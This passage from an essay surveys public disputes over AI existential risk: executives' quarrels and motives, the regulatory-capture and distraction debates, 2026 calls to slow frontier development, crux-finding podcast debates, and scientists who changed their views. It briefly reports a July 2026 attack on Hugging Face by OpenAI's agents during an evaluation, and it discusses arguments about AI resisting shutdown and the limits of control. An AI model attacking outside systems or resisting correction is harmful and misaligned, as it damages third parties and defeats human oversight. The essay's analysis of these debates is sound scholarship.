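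Musk's best-known private quarrel was with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Musk described it under oath in 2026, in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding mission as a nonprofit. He testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said that would be fine as long as AI survived. By Musk's account, he called this insane, and Page called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI (Dawn, *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*). Musk dated the conversation to 2015 and gave it as the reason OpenAI exists (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*).

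Sworn testimony is better evidence than the retellings in books and magazines, but it still relies on one man's memory of a conversation a decade earlier, and he was seeking more than $150 billion in damages. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that the lawsuit was "sour grapes" from someone who had lost a power struggle.

If Musk's account is accurate, he and Page disagreed about whether human extinction would be bad, not about how likely it was. The outcome Page described might not count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, because an AI civilization could be Earth-originating intelligent life with good prospects. Most people would side with Musk, but evidence about AI can't settle the disagreement because it is about values.

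The trial also exposed the executives' own interests. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), Musk argued that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep profit-seekers from controlling it, and later acknowledged that his company xAI is for-profit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has repeatedly said he has no direct stake in the company. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he confirmed an indirect one through the start-up investor Y Combinator.

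Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, quarrelled publicly about AI in July 2017. Musk told a meeting of US governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilization. On 23 July, Zuckerberg said in a livestream that he did not understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios", and called this "pretty irresponsible". He expected AI to save lives by diagnosing diseases and preventing car crashes. Two days later Musk wrote on Twitter, "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited."

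Neither man addressed a premise of the argument. Zuckerberg had a serious point about the harm done by delay, which Jones's models later included, but lives saved by self-driving cars don't show that a more powerful system would be safe. Musk attacked Zuckerberg's competence instead of answering him. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told *Wired* that month that focusing on the existential threat was "doubly distracting" because it drew attention away from both AI's potential for good and the problems AI was already causing. Musk's similar exchange with Pinker the following year at least produced a distinction between narrow and general AI.

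### Baptists, bootleggers and the open-source dispute

In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A week later the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World", which applied the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" to AI. Baptists supported bans on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers did so because they could sell alcohol illegally. Andreessen wrote that the Baptists in AI sincerely fear the technology, while the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" that start-ups and open-source projects could not challenge.

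Besides questioning motives, Andreessen argued against the risk itself. He called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", because a machine will not come alive any more than a toaster will. This argument fails against Russell's coffee robot, which could resist being switched off without being alive, as long as it had a goal and could plan. Andreessen's argument about bootleggers concerns regulation, and he has a financial reason to oppose the rules he criticized because his firm invests in AI start-ups.

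*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* gives a strong reply to the claim that executives talk up the danger to control policy. Industries that want to influence regulation have usually played down the harm their products do, as tobacco and energy companies did. Technology executives also have plenty of influence without talking about extinction. The signatories of the 2023 statement included academics and others with no AI company to protect.

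The leading companies' response to a California bill also counts against a simple version of the capture charge. In 2024 the state's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. If the companies wanted safety rules to shut out smaller competitors, the bill would have been a good opportunity, although they may have hoped for different rules.

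In a post on X addressed to Max Tegmark on 29 October 2023, Yann LeCun accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting regulatory capture. He wrote that Tegmark, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open research on AI. If the three men's "fear-mongering campaigns" succeeded, he wrote, a small number of companies would control AI, which he considered a catastrophe.

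Andrew Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. Hinton called this a conspiracy theory and countered, "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat." LeCun replied that Hinton and Bengio were inadvertently helping the companies.

Hinton had given up a job at a large technology company, which is good evidence that he was sincere. But Ng had accused companies, and LeCun's reply treated Hinton as, in Andreessen's terms, a sincere "Baptist" rather than a self-interested "bootlegger". A company can exploit a sincere warning, so Hinton and LeCun could both be right. LeCun also had an interest, because his employer, Meta, released its models openly and stood to lose from restrictions on doing so.

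Hinton later turned from motives to LeCun's confidence. He complained that LeCun, by calling the risk minuscule, was giving great weight to his own opinion and almost none to those of equally qualified experts. The same complaint applies to anyone nearly certain of doom.

Bengio had answered LeCun earlier in October, on Facebook. He argued that even if one group can design safe AI, others may not, and compared releasing powerful systems openly to letting anyone have dangerous weapons. His reply was more useful than the exchange about motives because he identified a real conflict between two dangers. Open release makes it harder for a few companies to control AI, but nobody can take back a model that turns out to be dangerous. The right balance depends on how capable the model is, and LeCun and Bengio disagreed about that too.

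### Whether fear of extinction crowds out present harms

The journal *Nature* made the distraction argument in a June 2023 editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper that disputes the editorial, quotes its conclusion that discussion of "actual risks" is needed. Calling these risks "actual" assumes that existential risk is not one of them. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) quotes the critic Meredith Whittaker calling existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Her description, like Mitchell's use of the distraction argument at the Munk Debate, assumes that the risk is negligible.

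Whether warnings about extinction draw attention away from AI's present harms is a separate, empirical question. Häggström, whose sympathies are mainly with the people who study existential risk, points out that two neighboring fields need not compete for a fixed amount of attention. Suppose AI's effects on society get 100 units of attention, of which present harms get 80. If warnings about extinction then double the total to 200 and the share for present harms falls to half, present harms get 100 units, which is more than before. A researcher on bias who complained about the smaller share and an opponent who replied that the field had grown would both be right.

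The best direct test is by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news headlines with short lead texts, either all about existential risk, all about present harms or all about benefits, except for a control group that saw none. They then rated different effects of AI, including how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they were and how much they would matter.

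The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's ability to cause those harms by 0.18 points. People in every group considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who saw the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses. They had registered 69 across the three experiments, so three or four could be expected to pass the usual 5% test by luck. The effect did not reappear in the third experiment, which had more participants, so it was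 probably chance.

These experiments suggest that a few alarming headlines are unlikely to make people stop caring about bias or job losses. But people can rate both dangers nine out of ten, while a legislature with time for one bill, or a foundation with one grant to award, has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the result does not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

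*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* breaks the distraction argument into steps. According to the argument, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy, and leads companies to direct discussion towards the future and politicians to legislate for it. The paper examines whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would detract from efforts to address present harms.

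Most of the claims are poorly supported. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk but signed several on deepfakes and other present problems. An executive order from President Biden covered bias, fraud and job losses. Interest in AI ethics, as measured by internet searches and funding, held steady or grew.

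This is good evidence against the claim that present harms stopped receiving attention, but it can't show how much they would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. The paper concedes that there may be trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data helps with a present harm but may do nothing about existential risk. One of the paper's seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. By the reasoning above, that is a reason to check the evidence rather than reject it.

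Talk of extinction would also be a poor way to capture the public's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilize people in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children did best. The institutional version of the distraction argument is about legislators, who may react differently.

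### Where the executives stood in late 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He cited AI's growing ability to build its successors and the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with access much like an employee's, companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to bringing in the evaluators.

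Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Hassabis said the direction was correct. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an evaluation.

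Zuckerberg was still the least alarmed. On 15 September he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He cited Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns, so by then he was treating some risks as serious enough to hold back a product.

Critics repeated the old charges. The investor David Sacks said the companies were free to agree not to build superintelligence, and that demanding their preferred rules first would look like blackmail. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by any other name" because Amodei wanted exemptions from competition law so that the companies could coordinate. Days earlier, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had suggested that AI companies stressed security because they planned to sell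 security products. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked. All three men have interests of their own, and Nvidia earns more the faster AI companies build.

A company can slow down by itself, as Sacks says, but if only one did, it would lose customers to its rivals, and AI would advance almost as fast. An executive who sincerely feared the technology would therefore ask for a rule that binds everyone, but so would one who wanted to preserve his company's lead. The request is weak evidence for either motive.

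Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of motive, and in 2026 the record was mixed. OpenAI had paused some training for about two weeks that summer. On the day of Amodei's essay, Altman said it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to sell shares to the public that year. But International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes that the company's finance chief had already told employees that 2027 was the earliest likely date, so Altman gave up little. Anthropic was preparing its own share sale. It was also a major customer of Musk's data centers, which gave Musk a reason to be friendly.

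Karpf (2026), the most careful critic, believes Amodei is sincere but thinks commercial ambition comes first, because Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he argues that all the proposals would benefit Anthropic. An AI company that invites evaluators into its offices could withdraw the invitation, whereas governments require banks to accept supervisors. Evaluators paid far less than the engineers at the next desk would also be tempted to apply for jobs at the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of the energy company Enron, which failed to stop the fraud there.

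These objections point to real defects in the plan, which would exist even if Amodei had no financial interest. They also suggest better tests of his intentions than judging whether his essay sounds sincere. One could ask whether he would support evaluators whom the government appoints and pays, or rules that cost Anthropic more than its smaller competitors.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a follow-up dated November 2026, proposed principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily. Amodei also rejected the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on what developers and governments do. A law would meet Karpf's demand for enforcement, but its terms would determine whether it also protected Anthropic from competitors.

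## Livestreamed and podcast debates: whether opponents can find the point on which they differ

Arguing about opponents' motives rarely reveals why they hold their views on AI. Since 2023, people have also debated existential risk on hours-long podcasts and livestreams, and some have tried to find the exact point on which they differ.

### How to look for a crux

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches a method called double crux. Two people who disagree about a question look for a claim that one believes and the other rejects. The claim must be a crux for both, meaning that either would change their answer to the question if they changed their mind about the claim. They then investigate the claim instead of the original question.

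Suppose Nora puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at about 21%, while Tom puts it at about 2.5%. Nora expects superhuman AI in the 2030s and Tom expects it in the 2060s, so they start there. But Tom says an earlier date would hardly change his estimate, so the date isn't his crux. They then ask whether dangerous faults would show up in weaker systems, while engineers could still fix them. Tom is 95% sure they would, and Nora gives it only 30%. Both put the risk at 1% if the faults show up early and at 30% if they stay hidden. Their estimates are then:

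Nora: 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 1% = 21.3%

Tom: 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 1% = 2.45%

Nora and Tom's disagreement comes entirely from one number, and they can look for evidence about it. For example, one team could plant faults in larger and larger models while another tries to find them. But if Tom put the risk at 1% even with hidden faults, because he expected other machines to contain a dangerous one, the number would be a crux only for Nora, and the experiment could change her mind but not his.

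To find the point on which they differ, debaters have to say what would change their minds, which shows their opponents where to attack. A debater who wants to win over an audience has reason to withhold this, and to use any argument that might persuade a listener, even one his own belief doesn't depend on. The economist Noah Smith thinks people worried about AI have the opposite problem. In *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot*, he told Shapira that they had achieved nothing in Washington because they talked to policymakers as if they were on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI. He may be right that finding the point of disagreement and persuading an audience call for different ways of talking.

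Little evidence exists about how well double crux works. Sabien labels his account of it in *Double Crux* "preliminary/tentative". A commenter on an earlier version of *Double Crux* suspected that the crux matters less than giving people something to do other than try to win.

### George Hotz and Eliezer Yudkowsky

George Hotz, a programmer who founded a self-driving company, debated Yudkowsky for 90 minutes in August 2023, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moderating. Hotz accepted more of the argument than most skeptics do, agreeing that AI could improve itself and that intelligence doesn't determine goals. But he denied that an AI on a server farm could suddenly become powerful enough to kill everyone with microscopic robots, and asked for extraordinary evidence of that claim.

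Yudkowsky answered that his argument only required AI to end up far enough ahead of people, however long that took. Hotz kept returning to speed, and said several times that Yudkowsky had given up on the idea of a sudden intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky said he had not, but that his conclusion didn't depend on one. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* says that the two men passed over this subject too quickly and that they did disagree about it. That is probably true, but settling a real disagreement doesn't always change either side's conclusion.

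The next day, in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hotz (writing as geohot, 2023) set out how fast he thought machines would catch up with humans. He estimated that all the world's machines had 2 zettaflops of computing power, against 160,000 for all human brains, so the machines would need about 16 doublings to catch up. Manufacturers produced about 0.5 zettaflops a year, which he took to mean one doubling every four years. If annual production stays at a quarter of the total, each doubling takes only about three years, and the machines would catch up in about 50 years instead of 64. Neither estimate would have reassured Yudkowsky, who also thought the total for humans was misleading because people combine their thinking so badly.

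Near the end they reached a sharper disagreement. Yudkowsky expected superintelligent machines to cooperate with one another and not with people. Hotz thought they would fight among themselves, and used the prisoner's dilemma to explain why. With illustrative payoffs, A's first, it looks like this:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

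Whatever B does, A gains by defecting, and the same holds for B, so they end up with 1 each when they could both have had 3. Yudkowsky thought that superintelligent machines would have a strong motive to avoid this outcome and would be clever enough to do so.

MIRI had shown that certain simple programs can cooperate even in a single round if each can read the other's source code and prove things about what it will do. Hotz replied that real AI systems would be huge tables of numbers, that nobody could prove such things about them, and that no sensible negotiator hands over his source code. He was 99% sure that complex systems with limited time could not cooperate this way. This is a good objection to relying on MIRI's proofs, but machines might cooperate without proofs, as people do when they expect to meet again or when a court will enforce their contracts.

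geohot was delighted to have found an "empirical point of disagreement", and during the debate he had called it the whole crux. It was his crux, at most. Hotz had said earlier that the machines would go after easier sources of matter first, such as Jupiter, and that any later danger was a problem for future generations. When Patel asked why fighting among machines would save humans, the discussion turned to the fact that nature still exists alongside people, and to whether machines might like people enough to keep them around. Neither point depends on the machines fighting. *George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky AI Safety Debate* discusses his better answer, that people might play the machines off against each other. That could work while the machines still need human help. After that, people might be like villagers with two armies fighting over their valley. Hotz therefore had to show that conflict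 among machines would protect people, and the debate ended before he had.

Miessler (2023), in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, found the debate fun but frustrating. He wanted the two men to state a disagreement, give their positions and rebuttals, decide whether they had resolved it, and only then move on. With this structure, Hotz could have learned early on that winning the point about speed would not change Yudkowsky's conclusion.

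### Cruxes that debaters found, missed or dropped

Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, debated the physicist Guillaume Verdon on the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk* in February 2024. Verdon, who had posted online as "Beff Jezos", co-founded effective accelerationism, a movement to advance technology as fast as possible. Leahy asked whether society should ban any technology at all, with examples ranging from leaded petrol to a hypothetical way of destroying the universe. Verdon was more afraid of a few people controlling powerful technology than of many people having it.

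Leahy's extreme examples could show that there must be a limit somewhere, but not that AI is near it. The likely crux was whether widely available AI would help attackers more than defenders. If it helped defenders more, Leahy would have less reason to restrict it, and if it helped attackers more, Verdon's preference for spreading it would be much harder to justify. They reached this question but moved on to morality and institutions without resolving it.

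Robin Hanson's debate with Liron Shapira in July 2024 came closer to what CFAR recommends. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira put Hanson's p(doom) at under 1% and his own at about 50%. Doom Debates' *Preparing for my AI Doom Debate with Robin Hanson* (2024) shows that Shapira had studied Hanson's past debates and planned to concentrate on cruxes. Shapira acknowledges in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* that some viewers complained the debate was more like an interview. But asking an opponent many questions is a sensible way to find out what his belief depends on.

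Shapira thought he and Hanson had found the point on which they differed. In Doom Debates' *Robin Hanson Highlights and Post-Debate Analysis* (2024), he contrasts his own focus on "optimization power", Yudkowsky's term, with Hanson's focus on innovation across a whole economy. This is close to the question about architecture that Hanson had identified after debating Yudkowsky in 2011. Identifying the difference did not resolve it, and Shapira still thought Hanson was wrong.

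Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who created the software Mathematica, talked for about four hours on *Machine Learning Street Talk* in November 2024. Wolfram accepted that AI had risks but doubted that it would develop the kind of goals Yudkowsky feared. He is known for the idea of computational irreducibility, which holds that for many systems, the quickest way to find out what they will do is to run them. Yudkowsky thinks one can often predict where a capable system will end up without predicting its steps, as one can predict that a chess program will beat an amateur without knowing its moves.

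Whether a future AI would reliably steer towards some end looks like a crux for Wolfram, because he would have more reason to worry if it did. Wolfram and his opponent spent much of the time on consciousness and on what words such as "goal" mean, and never settled on one claim to test. Unlike a chess program's goal, which is known in advance, a future AI's goal was part of what they were arguing about.

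In spring 2026 an anonymous opponent who presented himself as the director of an AI laboratory paid $10,000 to debate Yudkowsky. Shapira (2026) had announced the debate on 1 May in *Who Paid $10,000 to Debate Yudkowsky*. The opponent began by forfeiting, then spent much of the time asking Yudkowsky to disavow violence against AI researchers, which Yudkowsky did repeatedly.

He also made Cowen's argument that nobody can predict the future well enough to be confident of doom. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can predict the winning lottery numbers either, which is why one can be confident that a particular ticket will lose. The comparison works only if futures in which people survive are as rare as winning tickets. A skeptic could have challenged him on this, but his opponent didn't, so they never identified the point on which they differed.

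Shapira tried a different format in Berkeley that June. *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity* (Shapira, 2026) divides his case into three claims: that godlike AI is coming soon, that people won't align the first such systems, and that even aligned ones would lead to a lethal situation. Members of the audience challenged each claim in turn, and the others voted on when to replace the challenger. Splitting up the case makes it easier to see what someone disputes, but an audience may vote out a challenger for being dull even when he is making progress.

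The format also makes it important to know how the claims fit together. Hotz had argued as though refuting one step in Yudkowsky's argument would be enough. In Shapira's argument, failed alignment and a lethal situation despite successful alignment are alternative routes to disaster. If he gave the first a 60% chance, and the second a 60% chance if people avoided the first, the total risk would be 84%. Completely convincing him that alignment would succeed would reduce it only to 60%.

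People's positions also don't divide neatly into two camps, although one-on-one debates tend to hide this. In *Will AI Destroy Us?*, Aaronson describes a 2023 podcast discussion with Yudkowsky and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in which he sometimes sided with Marcus against Yudkowsky and sometimes with Yudkowsky against Marcus.

### Opponents who wrote together

In April 2025 two groups published widely read forecasts. "AI 2027" described a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon become superintelligent. "AI as Normal Technology", by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that AI would change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. The two groups debated each other several times. In a guide on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explained why a "middle ground" between the two views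 is hard to find.

In July 2025 members of both groups attended a two-day workshop at CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. They looked for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none. In an earlier collaboration, worried and skeptical forecasters had also found that they differed mostly about the distant future. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who attended the workshop, then drafted a joint statement, which Narayanan, Kapoor and three authors of "AI 2027" rewrote until it represented their views.

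Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025) lists eleven points of agreement. Both sides thought AI would be at least as important as the internet. They agreed that nobody had solved alignment, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that no current system should control anything critical by itself. They also supported independent audits and thought a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

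Much of the agreement depends on what they call strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both groups accept that AI is a normal technology before that point, and that it would not be one if developers built and deployed strong AGI within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded little by agreeing to this, because they did not expect strong AGI to be built and deployed that soon. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who wrote "AI 2027", gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively. Their April estimates had been two to four years earlier, and they attributed the change to events and to improvements in their forecasting model.

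They also agreed that AI might soon match the best people on almost every existing test, yet at the end of 2029 still be unable to reliably do an everyday task like booking a flight. The ARC-AGI scores show that the first part of this prediction is quickly coming true. Both also expected that AI would not independently discover new science by early 2029. That already looks doubtful in mathematics, where AI has helped to solve problems that had been open for decades.

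The main remaining disagreement was over what limits progress. Kokotajlo and his colleagues, who wrote "AI 2027", expect rapid acceleration once AI fully automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can't build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it needs feedback from real-world use, which takes time. The groups also disagree about control. Both want safeguards that work even if alignment fails, but Kokotajlo's group expects such safeguards to fail against superhuman systems. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects six claims, including the claim that control is enough without alignment.

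Narayanan and Kapoor come close to naming a crux when they say their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. A reader of Asterisk asked what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The statement doesn't answer this, though the two groups said they were working on measurements that would show which future was coming. It would help if they agreed in advance how much acceleration in research would count as evidence, because both sides expect some from partial automation.

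This collaboration went further than the live debates, probably in part because the participants could revise their wording, had someone to write a first draft, and had no audience to entertain. But they also chose to work together after months of argument, so they may have been unusually willing to agree. Nobody knows whether the same method would work for LeCun and Yudkowsky.

### What podcast guests disagree about

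Researchers can also look for the point of difference between people who have never debated each other. In the study first released in December 2025, Koçak and colleagues analyzed 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. Two language models independently broke each guest's argument about AI into premises, and a third combined their results. The models labeled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a cause, a definition or a value judgment. They also added unstated premises that the argument needed. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments to find where the reasoning first differed.

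The guests disagreed about existential risk mainly because they had different causal premises and forecasts. They did not differ significantly over moral values. The underlying question was whether designers can anticipate what an advanced AI system will do or whether it will develop properties nobody foresaw.

For example, according to the models, LeCun's optimism rests partly on the premises that AI will progress gradually and that people can control its behavior through design. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concluded that nobody could adequately control a superintelligent system. Both presumably want people to survive, so appeals to shared values would not bring them closer to agreement.

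The result is encouraging, because research can in principle settle disagreements about causes, while disagreements about values may need a compromise. But Koçak and colleagues report that in an earlier test, language models attributed too many conflicts to differences over causes. Their podcast study may therefore overstate how much guests' disagreements are about causes. The study also relied on the models to infer unstated premises, and it assumed that every guest was trying to be consistent.

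Even an accurate analysis of this kind might not find a crux. LeCun and Yampolskiy may disagree about whether AI will progress gradually, but Christiano and Carlsmith think misaligned AI could be dangerous even if it does. Yampolskiy might be just as worried if he were convinced that progress will be gradual, but someone would have to ask him to find out.

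## AI scientists who changed their minds, and their reasons

Several well-known AI scientists have publicly changed their minds about existential risk and explained why, and most of them became more worried. Their reasons show what their earlier views depended on. The last column of the table gives the premise each scientist mainly revised.

| Scientist | Earlier view | Later view | Premise |
|---|---|---|---|
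| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2000: superintelligence will be good, so people should hasten it | About 2003: it could kill everyone unless its designers get its goals right | 3: goals may differ |
| Stuart Russell | 1995: designers should give a machine a fixed objective | From about 2014: fixed objectives are the problem | 3 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2015: no human-level AI before 2070 | 2023: AI will surpass people within 5 to 20 years | 1: AI can surpass humans |
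| Yoshua Bengio | 2019: human-level AI is decades to centuries away | 2023: 5 to 20 years, and nobody knows how to control it | 1, then 5: failure to correct in time |
| Douglas Hofstadter | 2022: language models are clueless | 2023: machines will soon eclipse people | 1 |
| Alexander Turner | 2021: theorems suggest that AI would tend to seek power | 2024: many arguments for existential risk are wrong | 3 and 4: reason to resist correction |

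### Yudkowsky and Russell

In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute to build superintelligence as soon as possible. He reasoned that if anything is truly right, a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover it and act on it. In blog posts from 2008 he describes how he abandoned this view. He first accepted that designers might need to build in a good goal as a precaution, in case the machine could not discover morality by itself. While working out how to do this, he came to see an AI as a process that steers the world towards certain outcomes, which are not guaranteed to be good. By about 2003 he had concluded that his project could have destroyed the world if it had succeeded.

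This is essentially the orthogonality thesis, years before Bostrom named it. No AI system of the time was capable enough to frighten anyone, so Yudkowsky changed his mind because of an argument, which he worked out mostly on his own.

In 1995, Russell's textbook with Peter Norvig already included a section called "What if we do succeed?", but it also taught the standard method of giving a machine an objective and letting it optimize. He told *Quanta Magazine* in 2020 that he began to rethink this method during a sabbatical in Paris. He was listening to choral music on the metro when it struck him that the purpose of AI was to improve human experience. He then asked how a machine could know what that involved, which led him to propose machines that are uncertain about what people value.

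### Hinton

In 2023, Hinton mainly changed his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive. In 2015 he had told the *New Yorker* that he expected it "no sooner than 2070", but he was already pessimistic about controlling it. He said that a baby can control its mother, but that less intelligent things otherwise have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones.

Geoffrey Hinton believed for years that neural networks were inferior to brains, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. In spring 2023 he said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether neural networks would become more intelligent than people, the news agency UNB reported. Part of his reason, he told the BBC in remarks quoted by Fortune (2023), was that GPT-4 knew far more than any person, could already do simple reasoning, and was improving quickly.

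His main argument was about hardware. Engineers can run many copies of a network on different machines, let each copy learn from different data, and then combine the changes to their connections. Every copy then has everything the copies learned. People can't do this because every brain is wired differently, so they have to explain things to one another.

In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, which cites Hinton's argument, Bengio writes that speech carries about 39 bits per second. Suppose a network has a trillion connections and stores each one in 16 bits. Reading them all aloud at that rate would take about 13,000 years, while a link carrying 100 billion bits per second would transmit them in less than three minutes. The comparison somewhat overstates the machine's advantage, because a teacher can pass on an idea without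 describing every synapse involved. But the advantage is real, and companies already use it in training.

Hinton also suggested that digital networks may have a better learning method than brains do, because GPT-4 seemed to hold much more knowledge than a person with perhaps a hundredth as many connections. This part of his case is weaker, since such models are trained on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes. They may be better than brains at storing knowledge but worse at learning from a few examples.

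Both arguments support premise 1, and rapid sharing also helps explain how AI could gain power quickly. Neither argument covers what goals the machines would pursue, so Hinton relies on instrumental convergence for that.

### Bengio

Bengio had known the argument for years before it changed what he did. By 2019, when he tried to mediate between Russell and LeCun, he had read a draft of Russell's book *Human Compatible*. He writes that he understood the argument intellectually but had not absorbed what it meant for his own career. He still thought human-level AI was so distant, and probably so unlike current systems, that nobody could yet design safeguards for it.

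When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Yoshua Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by how well it used language. GPT-4 then showed clear progress at deliberate reasoning, though its designers had probably changed little besides the amount of computing power and data. Bengio had argued in his own papers that such reasoning required ingredients that existing systems lacked, and he had spent two years on a method that might supply them. He now gave a 90% chance that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. He read more about AI safety only after this change of view, and he concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

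He writes that he took so long to change his mind because researchers want to see their work as good for the world, so they push away the thought that it might be destructive or look for reassuring arguments. He kept thinking about his grandchild, who was 20 months old, and some days he wished he could forget the subject. TIME reports that adjusting took him all winter and much of the spring.

In an open letter to AI researchers, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, Bengio (2026) wrote that he had "minimized the arguments of some of my colleagues" and had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

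This account is believable, and Bengio had something to lose by giving it. It explains why he was slow to accept the argument, but it can't show that the argument is right. It could also be used to dismiss anyone who disagrees, since every AI researcher who isn't worried has a career to protect. Bengio mostly avoids this in his 2023 essay by asking people on both sides to look for such biases and admitting that he probably still has some. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he says he would really like someone to convince him that there is no need to worry.

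The essay also offers an explanation other than bias. In 1939 the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard both wanted to be cautious about the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction, which Fermi gave a 10% chance. Fermi thought this meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would work and preparing for it. Fermi's kind of caution suits a scientist deciding what to claim, and Szilard's suits someone deciding what to do. Two AI researchers with the same estimate of the risk could likewise disagree in public because they have different ideas of what caution requires.

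### Hofstadter

Hofstadter, a skeptic at the 2006 Singularity Summit, had private fears about AI long before he said publicly that he had changed his mind. In 2014 he told a room of Google engineers that their research terrified him. Melanie Mitchell, his former doctoral student, was there and asked him about it afterwards. He was afraid that human creativity would turn out to be easy to mechanize, which would diminish what he most valued in people.

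He continued to criticize the systems in public. In a 2022 article for *The Economist*, he described asking GPT-3 when the Golden Gate Bridge had been carried across Egypt for the second time, and getting October 2016 as the answer. He called the model "cluelessly clueless".

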